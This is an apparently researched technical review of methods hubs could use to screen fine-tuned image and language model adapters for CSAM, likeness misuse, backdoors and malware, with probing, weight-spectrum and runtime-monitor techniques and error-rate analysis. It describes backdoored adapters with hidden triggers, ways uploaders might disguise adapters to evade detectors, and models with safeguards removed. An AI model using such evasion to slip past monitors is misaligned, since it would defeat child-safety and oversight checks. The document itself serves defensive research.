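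The approximation is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether the two groups shift the activations differently and whether the method is robust. For example, halving every weight change in an adapter would halve the predicted shift, and could move the adapter across the classifier's boundary.

The method is automatic but takes a fair amount of compute. With 1,024 probes and 30 steps each, the model runs 30,720 times per adapter, about as much denoising as generating a thousand images. A hub would want to use fewer probes.

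A British hub may also break the law by running this test, even without the decoder, because UK law covers data that someone could convert into an indecent image. Suriyakumar told Zewe, in the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, "We never run the model all the way to the end," but the published procedure records activations throughout the denoising. By the last step, the computer holds a nearly finished latent that a decoder could turn into a picture. An adapter with a narrow subject may well generate that subject without a prompt.

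### Subject matter or training habits

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on legal images. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, using several public image collections for each class. The study covered three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev, which have between 860 million and 12 billion weights. The researchers randomized the rank, learning rate, number of images and length of training so that these settings could not be used to tell the classes apart.

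A second classifier, built for comparison, used the raw weights without running the model. It compressed each layer's weight changes into 256 numbers, each a random combination of those changes.

When adapters from every collection appeared in both the training and test sets, both classifiers were almost perfect. This is a little surprising, because an adapter could have been trained for only one step on one image, which would leave the base model nearly unchanged. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat these scores as a ceiling. In a harder test, they left one ordinary collection and one adult collection entirely out of training, then tested the classifiers on adapters from those two. Both classifiers still did well. The one using raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and the one using probing did better on SDXL.

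On those results alone, a hub might as well use the raw weights, which are quicker to read. To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers took the collections two at a time and trained classifiers to tell which of the two an adapter came from. If both collections contain ordinary pictures, a method that only distinguishes ordinary from adult material should do no better than guessing.

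On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, probing had an AUROC close to 0.5 for two collections of the same class and a high AUROC for an ordinary collection against an adult one. Raw weights distinguished the collections in both cases. On SDXL, probing also detected some differences between collections of the same class.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that the raw-weight classifier owed its advantage to peculiarities of the collections. This explanation seems incomplete, since a classifier that only recognised individual collections should fail on one it has never seen. The raw weights must also contain something that carries over between collections. The pairwise test does show that they contain a lot of other information, which a classifier may use when it happens to predict the class.

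Researchers collected 493 ordinary and 525 adult adapters for SDXL from Civitai, sorting them by their descriptions, user reports and an automatic check of their preview images. The makers of the adult adapters had used a median rank of 64, against 32 for the ordinary adapters, and a median learning rate twice as high, so the adult adapters' updates tended to be larger. A classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as the one that used the raw weights.

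An uploader could exploit this by scaling an adapter's weights down to a typical size. To simulate that, the researchers trained both classifiers on unmodified adapters, then tested them on adapters in which they had rescaled every layer's update to the same size:

| Classifier | AUROC on unmodified adapters | AUROC on rescaled adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

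The raw-weight classifier also became erratic, with its confidence interval widening from ±0.012 to ±0.095. Probing still worked in practice, though the linear approximation had not settled whether it would.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to raw weights, because a hub could rescale every adapter before training its classifier, which would then not depend on the size of the update. Suriyakumar and colleagues also say their rescaling leaves an adapter's behaviour intact. That would be true if every layer shrank by the same factor, since a user could turn up the adapter's strength to compensate. But rescaling each layer separately changes the balance between layers and may change the images the model generates. Rescaling is also the only manipulation they tried.

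The method can also miss ordinary uploads if it probes the wrong part of the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes of the image network missed every adapter that changed only the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. Probing both parts raised recall by 28 percentage points over the better of the two alone. A hub therefore has to know which parts of a model people fine-tune and probe layers in those parts.

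Africa and colleagues later ran Gaussian probing on harmless adapters of their own. Its AUROC was 0.967 for telling whether an adapter was trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and 0.986 for sorting adapters into seven broad subjects. Both scores were close to those of their own method, which reads the weights without running the model. Gaussian probing scored lower, at 0.860, when distinguishing adapters trained on different genera of animals and plants. These results from a separate group confirm that the activations carry information about an adapter's subject.

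### The test on CSAM adapters

For the main test, Suriyakumar and colleagues used CSAM adapters held by authorised organisations. The researchers never had these adapters, and they withheld how the organisations had obtained and verified them. They compared the CSAM adapters with around 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai, and trained classifiers to sort all the adapters into three classes.

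Probing detected every CSAM adapter:

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Probes per adapter | Lower 95% bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 512 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 512 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4 | 96% |

The last column allows for the small samples. If the true recall is R, the chance of detecting all n adapters is Rⁿ. With 18 adapters, a method with a recall of about 85%, which misses roughly one adapter in seven, would still have a 5% chance of detecting them all. Zewe's article calls the method "100 percent accurate" at identifying these adapters, but that figure is the recall and doesn't count false alarms.

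The paper is unclear about which class of adapter produced most of those false alarms. According to its main text, the rates were highest on FLUX, where the classifier labelled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of adult adapters as CSAM. The caption to the error chart gives rates of 2–4% for adult adapters, and under 1% for ordinary adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models. The text and caption could both be correct, because the caption gives no figure for ordinary adapters on FLUX, but the main text may have swapped the two classes.

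Suriyakumar and colleagues accept that an ordinary adapter flagged as CSAM is almost certainly a mistake. The maker of a flagged adult adapter, however, might have included abuse material in the training data, and they recommend investigating such cases. If the 4.21% comes from adult adapters, some of those flags may be correct. Even an error rate below 1% could mean that most flags on a large hub are false alarms.

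The raw-weight classifier did much worse here, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 when separating CSAM adapters from the others. The researchers attribute this to training on few examples, each a very long list of numbers, which makes it easy for a classifier to fit chance patterns in the training set.

The study's design could have made probing look more effective than it is. All the harmless adapters came from Civitai, and all the harmful ones came from elsewhere. If the two sources differ in some other way, such as the training software people used, a classifier could separate the adapters by that difference. A few people may also have made many of the CSAM adapters. In that case, similar files by the same maker would have appeared in both the training and test sets, making the test files easier to classify than uploads from someone new. The earlier evidence that probing responds to content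 makes these explanations less likely, but doesn't rule them out. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the classes are separable in these data, and do not claim near-perfect detection on a working hub.

A hub would also need someone else to train the classifier, since it cannot lawfully collect CSAM adapters to train it on. An authorised organisation could train the classifier and share only its weights. The paper anticipates that some organisations may start using the method in partnership with Thorn, and asks anyone who finds a way round it to report it privately first.

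The method is less promising for NCII. It would classify an adapter trained on clothed photographs of an actor as ordinary, even if people download it to make pornography. It would classify an adapter trained on explicit photographs as adult, whether or not the person in them had consented.

### Checking for a particular person or character

A hub that has a few pictures of someone can check a model for their likeness without generating it. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma et al., 2025) introduced a method for this called PAIA (prompt-agnostic image-free auditing).

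PAIA uses the task on which diffusion models are trained. The tester adds known random noise to a picture, and the model tries to predict the noise. A model that has learned a face should do this better on pictures of that face. Let ε be the noise, z the noisy picture in compressed form, and ε̂ a model's prediction. The basic measure is the difference between the squared errors of the fine-tuned model and the base model:

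E = |ε̂_fine-tuned(z) − ε|² − |ε̂_base(z) − ε|²

Suppose the base model's error on a photograph of an actor is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.15. E, the fine-tuned error minus the base error, is −0.05. If the errors on a stranger's photograph are 0.20 and 0.21, E is +0.01. The adapter has reduced the model's error on the actor and slightly increased it on the stranger, which suggests that the actor was in the adapter's training data.

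The predictions also depend on the prompt, and the tester may not know the trigger word. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt matters most in the early, noisy steps, when the model sets the layout of the picture. Those steps are also the most informative about what the model has learned. PAIA therefore uses the base model's weights, without the adapter, in the layers through which the prompt acts during the first half of the process. In the second half it uses the whole adapter.

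PAIA checks whether the errors for the target person stand out from those for about a hundred unrelated pictures, rather than using a fixed threshold. It worked about as well on adapters that Yuan and colleagues had trained with misleading trigger words, identifying celebrities with 94% accuracy. Methods that search for a revealing prompt, generate pictures and classify them reached at most 82% on the same adapters.

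Yuan and colleagues also tested PAIA on 690 adapters from Civitai, using ten pictures of the right subject and ten unrelated pictures for each adapter. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for films to 96.9% for cartoon characters. For the 174 celebrity adapters, the reported percentages correspond to 162 correct matches and nine false ones. Many of the mistakes across the four categories involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film.

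PAIA cannot screen for CSAM, because the tester would need illegal pictures as examples, an objection Suriyakumar and colleagues also raise. It is much better suited to complaints about likeness. Someone who suspects that an adapter depicts them could send the hub ten ordinary photographs, and the check would take about eight minutes. Checking each further person against the same adapter takes less than a minute, but comparing a single new adapter with all 16,078 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified on Civitai would take one machine ten days. The hub would also need photographs of everyone it wanted to protect, which would mean building a large database of faces.

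In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, a report listed by the University of Bristol, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that combines four methods: analysing how a model represents concepts as numbers, classifying the path it takes from noise to picture, inspecting its weights, and encoding it with another neural network. They recommend controlled experiments as the next step, so the framework has no error rates to compare with those of probing or PAIA. ESGI's brief of the same title, written for a mathematics study group, limits the work to harmless models of things like food and vehicles.

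### Activation differences in language models

Generating text is usually lawful, so testers of language models have less need to avoid output. But they still don't know what to ask, and activations can help with that. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on one narrow subject shifts its activations towards that subject, even when it processes unrelated text.

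They gave 10,000 random passages, mostly from the web, to a fine-tuned model and its base model, and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). For the token in position j, the average difference is

δⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [hⱼ(xᵢ; fine-tuned) − hⱼ(xᵢ; base)]

where xᵢ is the i-th of N passages and hⱼ is the list of activations. The content of the passages largely averages out, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning has added.

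To interpret the shift, Minder and colleagues first converted it into the words that the model associates with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "culinary". They then amplified the shift and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which made its answers resemble the training data. This second step produces text, so the full method would not meet Suriyakumar and colleagues' first requirement.

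An AI agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to guess what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned:

| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clues and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation clues only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models, no clues | 39% | 1% |

One of the 33 models was trained only on number sequences written by another model, and this training gave it a preference for cats. The training data never mentioned cats, but the agent identified the preference from the activation clues alone.

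The method might give useful results even when a hub has no record of an upload's immediate parent. In most of their experiments, Minder and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the chat model it was trained from, which had itself been fine-tuned from an earlier model. When they compared five narrowly trained models with the earlier versions instead, the agent did about as well.

The traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards baking. This helps less when the examples vary. Adding even one unrelated passage for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training examples, the agents' average grade did not exceed the level for identifying the broad subject. General chat training left little or no trace, and training on a somewhat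 broader field left a partial one.

The method would therefore work best on uploads with a single narrow subject, and could miss a harmful subject that makes up a small part of a varied dataset. People often add general text to keep a model from getting worse at other tasks, so a weak trace is not evidence of concealment. None of the 33 models was abliterated, and an abliterated model may not have learned any new subject. As in AuditBench, every model had something to find, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

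*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model's internal representations, instead of its generated answers, to estimate how robust its safeguards are. This is closer to measuring capability than to finding out what somebody trained the model for.

### Combined adapters and base models

Gaussian probing and PAIA both examine one adapter at a time, but people often load several together or merge them into a new file. Two adapters can each pass a test and still produce prohibited pictures when combined. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude stacked and merged adapters from their definition, and Yuan and colleagues leave stacked ones to future work. A hub could probe a merged model uploaded as a single file, but nobody has measured how well a classifier trained on single adapters would work on one. Testing every combination of separate adapters in advance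 would be impractical, since 100,000 adapters make about five billion pairs.

The test also does not detect harm that the base model could already do. All adapters for a base model share its abilities, so a classifier cannot use those abilities to tell the adapters apart. Developers can try to keep a base model from learning to make CSAM by removing pictures of children from its training data, but *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that the best of more than 20 automated methods caught only 94% of such pictures. In a dataset of billions of images, the missed 6% would amount to millions. An adapter that adds nothing harmful could therefore pass the test correctly and still run on a base model capable of producing CSAM.

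Suriyakumar and colleagues hope to extend probing to base models, but they would need labeled examples to train a classifier. Civitai alone supplied hundreds of ordinary and adult adapters for a single base model. There are far fewer base models, and their activations are not directly comparable because their architectures differ.

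## Reading specialisation from the weights

Gaussian probing runs a model thousands of times to find out what an adapter does to it. Weight-space screening instead examines the numbers in the adapter file, which contains every change that fine-tuning made. It runs on an ordinary computer without loading the base model. It also avoids the legal problem of running a suspect image model, because it generates no images, not even partial ones.

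Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, showed that a neural network can identify the subject of an adapter's training images from the adapter's weights. They trained 100,000 Stable Diffusion adapters, each on one of ten kinds of photograph, such as dogs, aeroplanes or fruit, and then trained a small network to predict the kind. With a set of 1,000 adapters, 700 of them used to train the network, the best accuracy was 42%, compared with 10% for random guessing. With 10,000 adapters it was 81%, and with 50,000 it was 93%. They also trained 160 adapters, half of them on explicit images, and reported that the weights were enough to tell the two halves apart. However, every adapter in the main collection had the same rank, learning rate and length of training, so little besides the images could make the weights differ, whereas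 uploads to a real hub vary in all three settings.

Raw weights are also awkward to learn from because many different files describe the same update. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the whole file but leaves the product BA, and so the update, unchanged. It makes more sense to learn from the update's effect on a layer.

### The direction an adapter adds

A layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and the adapter adds ΔWx to the layer's output. Imagine giving ΔW every possible input of length 1. If x has two numbers, these inputs form a circle, and the matrix stretches the circle into an ellipse. The longest axis of the ellipse is the direction in which the adapter can push the layer's output furthest. This direction is the leading left singular vector, u₁. The input that causes the biggest push is the leading right singular vector, v₁, and the size of the push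 is the largest singular value, σ₁. Every matrix is a sum of such pushes, from the largest to the smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An adapter of rank 8 has at most eight of them in each layer. Africa and colleagues keep only u₁.

To see why that might be enough, suppose an adapter has learned to draw one particular dog. Each layer needs a cue, a, that indicates when the dog is wanted, and a direction, w, to add to the output when the cue is present. The simplest update that does this is

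ΔW = γwaᵀ

where γ is the strength. For any input x,

ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

The part in brackets is a single number that measures how well the input matches the cue, so the input controls how much of w the layer adds, but not the direction. The ellipse collapses to a line along w, so u₁ is w scaled to length 1, possibly with its sign flipped.

For example, let w = (3, 4), a = (2, 1) and γ = 1. Multiplying each number in w by each number in a gives

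| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 6 | 3 |
| Second output | 8 | 4 |

The input (1, 0) produces (6, 8), and the input (0, 1) produces (3, 4). Both outputs lie along the same line, and scaling either to length 1 gives u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the adapter's strength doubles all four numbers in the table but does not change u₁. A different trigger word also leaves u₁ unchanged if it changes only the cue. With a = (1, 5), for example, the rows become (3, 15) and (4, 20), and u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8).

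Real updates are messier, but training pushes them towards this form. Each step adds a small multiple of gxᵀ to a layer's weights, where x is the layer's input and g is the direction in which its output should move. If all the training pictures show the same dog, the directions share a common part, so that at step t, gₜ = λₜw + ξₜ, where ξₜ is whatever is peculiar to that step. With step size η, the sum over all steps is

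ΔW ≈ ηwaᵀ + E

where a = Σₜ λₜxₜ and E = η Σₜ ξₜxₜᵀ. As long as E is small compared with the first term, u₁ stays close to w. LoRA trains B and A instead of changing ΔW directly, but B starts at zero, and Africa and colleagues prove that the first step then alters only the cue side and preserves w. The argument is an idealisation, and they rely on experiments to show that it holds well enough in practice.

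### Testing the method on harmless adapters

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues take u₁ from 16 matrices in the layers through which the prompt affects the image. They join these 16 vectors into one list of 12,480 numbers and train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, on lists from adapters whose subjects they know.

The main test used 957 harmless adapters, trained with randomised ranks, learning rates and optimisers. They covered seven categories: faces grouped by age, genera of animals and plants, birds, scenes, objects, textures and types of land cover. The average AUROC for telling each category from the rest was 0.976. Naming the right category is harder, and the classifier's accuracy at this averaged about 76% across the categories. It mostly confused similar kinds of picture, such as birds and scenes.

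Several checks support the explanation based on w. The AUROC fell to 0.822 with v₁, which corresponds to the cue, and was 0.850 with only the size of each layer's update. The classifier also did no better than chance at predicting an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser from u₁. This is an advantage over the raw-weight classifier that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested, which seemed to rely partly on such incidental features.

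Most categories came from a single collection, so a classifier might still recognise where the training pictures came from instead of what they show. Birds appeared in two collections, which allowed a check. A bird detector trained and tested on both scored 0.957. When trained on one and tested on the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection it was trained on. Africa and colleagues reasonably conclude that u₁ carries information about birds themselves. But the drop is large, and people who upload adapters to a hub will have used pictures from thousands of sources the detector has never seen.

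The test most relevant to child safety concerned apparent age. The researchers trained 300 adapters on AI-generated faces of children, youths and adults, all from one collection, so differences between image sources could not reveal the age group. The AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on a version of FLUX, although each base model needed its own detector.

Most uploads on a hub have nothing to do with age, and a useful detector should not confidently assign them to an age group. Africa and colleagues tested theirs on 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The detector divides 100% among child, youth and adult, so about 33% for each is no better than a guess. The highest of the three figures averaged 36.7% and never exceeded 70%, the threshold the researchers had set for a confident answer. With no confident errors in 627 adapters, the true rate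 of such errors for similar adapters is probably below 0.5%.

The detector was also never confident about 100 further adapters trained on people, with no age labels. Africa and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the detector does not react to faces in general. But it could also be a weakness, because people have apparent ages whether or not anybody labels them. If those adapters depicted recognisable adults or children, the detector should have been able to tell which. Its low confidence may mean that, like the bird detector, it works poorly on data from a new source.

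A training set can also mix ages, so the researchers made 270 adapters from sets of adult and child faces, with between 10% and 90% children. Although the detector had learned only from unmixed sets, the probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of children and passed 50% when that share was about 55%. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ordering. In another test, the researchers mixed faces into the training pictures for an unrelated subject. These adapters could be distinguished from ones trained without faces even when faces made up only 5–10% of the pictures, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.88.

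### Noise, compression and hidden triggers

An uploader may alter an adapter to save space or to disguise it. Africa and colleagues trained the age detector on unaltered adapters and then tested it on altered ones:

| Change to the adapter | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| All weights multiplied by 4 or by ¼ | 0.992 |
| Every layer's update set to the same size | 0.992 |
| Weights stored with 8 bits each | 0.992 |
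| Weights stored with 4 bits each | 0.990 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

Rescaling doesn't turn u₁ because it changes lengths, not directions. Noise and rounding turn u₁, but only a little when one push is much larger than the rest. In the two-by-two example, changing the last number from 4 to 5 turns u₁ by about 1.5 degrees. Random noise has no preferred direction, so across thousands of numbers it tends to cancel out.

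These changes are fairly crude, however. The researchers found two other ways of disguising an adapter that were moderately effective and withheld the details, so the detector would do worse against a determined uploader than the table suggests. They also did not test adapters that change only the text encoder, the part of the model that gave Gaussian probing trouble.

One test included 60 adapters that changed a subject's apparent age only when the prompt contained a rare trigger word. Training on ordinary pictures of people kept their output normal without the trigger. Another 60 adapters learned to change apparent age without a trigger. The AUROC for detecting the age specialisation from the weights was 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 for those with one.

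The 0.83 should be compared with a chance level of 0.5, not the "chance floor" of 0.33 that Africa and colleagues use. Guessing among three equally common age groups is right a third of the time, so 0.33 is the chance level for accuracy, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many classes there are. The researchers' own control experiment, with shuffled labels, gave an AUROC of 0.500. The score for the hidden adapters is therefore about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect, which is still a good result. The AUROC was 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths, who matter too because the law on CSAM protects everyone under 18.

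The classifier also distinguished the hidden adapters from the open ones perfectly. A hub shouldn't treat the classifier as a detector of bad intent, because the two groups were trained differently, and people also use rare triggers and regularisation for innocent purposes.

### Harmless stand-ins for an illegal target

All of these adapters were harmless, and the age detector learned from ordinary faces, so it can detect that an adapter draws children but not whether the adapter is meant for abuse. It would flag an adapter that parents trained on family portraits, or one made by a company that sells school uniforms. Innocent adapters like these are the difficult cases for a hub, which could wrongly accuse every one of their uploaders even if the detector identified every subject correctly. The 627 unrelated adapters do not test for this mistake because none of them was about children.

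It could also miss real CSAM adapters. Pictures of abuse differ from portraits in much more than the subject's age, and the strongest change in each layer might reflect something else. Tests on legal adapters have been a poor guide to this before. Suriyakumar and colleagues' raw-weight classifier did far worse on real CSAM adapters than on legal ones. The leading direction is a better-chosen feature and its performance may drop less, but nobody has published a test of it on CSAM adapters.

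Africa and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the method would work on CSAM adapters. Like other child-safety researchers, they used harmless stand-ins because they could not ethically or lawfully make real CSAM adapters. They propose that hubs use the detector's confidence to decide which adapters staff should review first, rather than remove everything it flags. The detector would be one layer of moderation, alongside metadata checks and software that recognises known abuse images. They hope law enforcement and safety teams will test the method in more realistic settings.

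This is a fair answer to the parents if a flag leads only to a review. But a reviewer who cannot lawfully run the adapter may have little else to examine if the page is blank, and the family's adapter would look the same as an abuser's. Training a second detector on legal adult adapters could narrow the list to uploads that score highly on both age and sexual content, which would spare most family portraits. It is unclear whether both signals would be detectable in a single adapter, since u₁ captures only the strongest change in each layer. Keeping the top three left singular vectors might help. On the harmless adapters, this raised the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.985.

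A hub could also combine weights and activations. When Africa and colleagues averaged the predictions from u₁ and Gaussian probing, the AUROC rose to as much as 0.995, which suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes.

### Backdoors in language-model adapters

Researchers have used singular values to look for backdoors in language models, meaning behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, such as "when this word appears, write that one", so it should concentrate the update in one strong direction. Learning to answer varied questions should spread the update out. One measure of concentration is the leading singular value's share of the total:

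share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8, and values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) combine this share with four other statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, how evenly the singular values are spread, and whether a few of the update's entries are unusually large. They calculate all five for each of four matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, they fitted a logistic regression to 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones, then tested it on 50 of each and found no errors in any family.

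With only 50 clean adapters per family, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms. The test was also rather easy, because the training and test sets used the same two triggers, and all the adapters in the main test had the same rank and changed the same layer. The researchers assumed the attacker did not know about the detector, and suggest that one who did could train the backdoor to leave a less concentrated trace.

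The trace also varies. The overall size of the update was one of the weakest clues in that study, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61 on its own. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, simple measures of size perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in one group of adapters for a small Qwen model. Both results can be right, because a backdoor's size depends on its training. A hub that relied on either clue would be guessing how its uploaders train their models.

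In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a small Llama model. He trained some on examples of good answers and others on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that training rewarded the more harmful or less helpful answer. A classifier that used the sizes, shapes and directions of the weight updates told these groups apart perfectly. For 24 of the adapters, its score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

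Paul then took a detector trained on the reversed-preference adapters and tested it on a third kind, which he had made by calculating a change to the model's behaviour and writing it directly into the weights. The AUROC was 0.00, and the detector scored all of these adapters as healthier than the ones it was trained to flag. The example is extreme because the third kind of adapter also left the model unable to write coherent text, and few people would download one. But the detector had clearly learned the marks of one training method, and a hub cannot control which method its uploaders use.

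Detecting a missing behaviour raises a similar difficulty. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) found that simple weight checks can confuse models that had their safeguards removed with models that had ordinary fine-tuning.

### Using the weights to monitor a running model

If the leading directions of an update correspond to new behaviour, a program can also watch for those directions while the model is in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor called WeightWatch that does this. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the top 20 left singular vectors of the difference for each of two matrices per layer. During a conversation, WeightWatch measures how closely the model's activations align with each of these directions. It records the highest and lowest values seen so far and flags any conversation that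 goes outside that range.

This needs no examples of bad behaviour, and the false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. Suppose it has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one is ordinary too. The chance that the newest of the n conversations has the highest value in a given direction is 1/n, and the chance that it has the lowest is also 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

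2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations the limit is roughly 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors that switched off their safeguards. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the completions that followed a trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because some trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the range. False positive rates were below 1% throughout. The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of completions about that topic.

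The same directions can give clues to what a model specialises in. The researchers ran a million conversations through three popular language models and had GPT-5.1 summarise those that scored highest and lowest in each direction. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 and one for OLMo. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and the researchers confirmed that OLMo's training data contained such prompts.

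However, WeightWatch can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it monitors. If nobody uses the trigger, nothing goes outside the range. It is therefore a poor way to screen a new upload, but a hub could plausibly use it to monitor the demos it hosts, where visitors who know the trigger might eventually type it. The hub cannot monitor conversations with downloaded copies of the model.

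### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, could read the raw weights of a small neural network and work out what the network did. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tested this over three days at the Alan Turing Institute and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave Astra the weights of networks that play simple video games, but no tools for running code. Astra named the right game all 12 times, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights.

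Most of the information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. On the researchers' own version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. A comparable result for an upload would reveal which subjects the model deals with but not what it does with them.

Goworek and colleagues then tried something closer to an audit. They gave Astra two small language models, or two adapters and their base model, as plain text. Astra could read and write files but not run any code. The instructions said that one of the two was poisoned or malicious, and Astra had to choose:

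| What Astra had to find | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter trained to lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 |

Guessing would get seven or more out of ten right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability. The last result is no better than chance. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but those trials reused the same four adapters, so a quirk in one of them could have influenced many of the answers.

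Even when Astra chose correctly, it never identified the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after a particular keyword. In the model poisoned throughout its training, Astra noticed that the weights for some very rare tokens looked trained, while in the clean model they looked untouched. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. In the model poisoned afterwards, it mostly concluded that somebody had trained the model to stop writing early, which was also wrong. If a hub removed a model, sending the uploader an explanation like that would be worse than sending none.

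The scores also don't measure false alarms, because one of the two files was always bad. A hub would have to judge a single upload that is probably harmless. The poisoned models had only 190 million weights, whereas many language models on public hubs have billions, far too many to read as text. But a hub would have no reason to impose the experiment's ban on running code. An agent that can calculate singular vectors, guess what they mean and test the guess by running the model would have much more evidence, at least for language models, which are usually lawful to run.

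## Error rates when a whole hub is screened

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads in a month, somewhat more than Hugging Face's recent net gain of about 72,000, and that 100 of them, or 0.1%, are harmful. The hub screens every upload with a test that has 96% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The test flags 96 of the harmful uploads and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 96/1,095, or about 9%.

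Suriyakumar and colleagues reported a false positive rate of at most 4.21% for Gaussian probing. At that maximum rate, screening the whole hub would produce about 4,206 false flags a month, and precision would be about 2%.

It helps to write the result as a ratio. With base rate p, recall R and false positive rate F, a hub with N uploads gets NpR true flags and N(1 − p)F false ones, so

true flags / false flags = p/(1 − p) × R/F

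The first fraction depends on the hub and the second on the test. In this example the ratio is 1/999 × 96, or about 0.096. Raising recall from 96% to 100% would barely change it, but dividing the false positive rate by ten would multiply it by ten. F has to be about 0.096% for half the flags to be correct, and about 0.011%, or 11 false flags in the month, for nine in ten to be correct.

The 0.1% base rate is invented, and precision depends heavily on it. With recall fixed at 96%, precision would be:

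| Base rate | F = 4.21% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

A hub therefore needs a separate error-rate calculation for each kind of harm. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes this point about a system for detecting abusive social media accounts, which were about 5% of all accounts. Accounts belonging to child sexual abuse offenders are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier for them needs much lower error rates to reach the same precision.

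### What malware scanners have found

The closest public record of screening at this scale comes from scanners that look for malicious code in model files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran four such scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, but the researchers inspected these by hand and found that only 8 were malicious. The combined precision was therefore 1.4%, and the false positive rate was about 5.6%.

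These four scanners read a file without running it and look for functions that attackers use, many of which also appear in harmless models. Ali and Case also built their own scanner, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in isolation and watches for harmful actions such as sending out stolen passwords. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026, it found 41 malicious ones, or about 0.04%. The true share is probably higher, since ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models that the other scanners had found.

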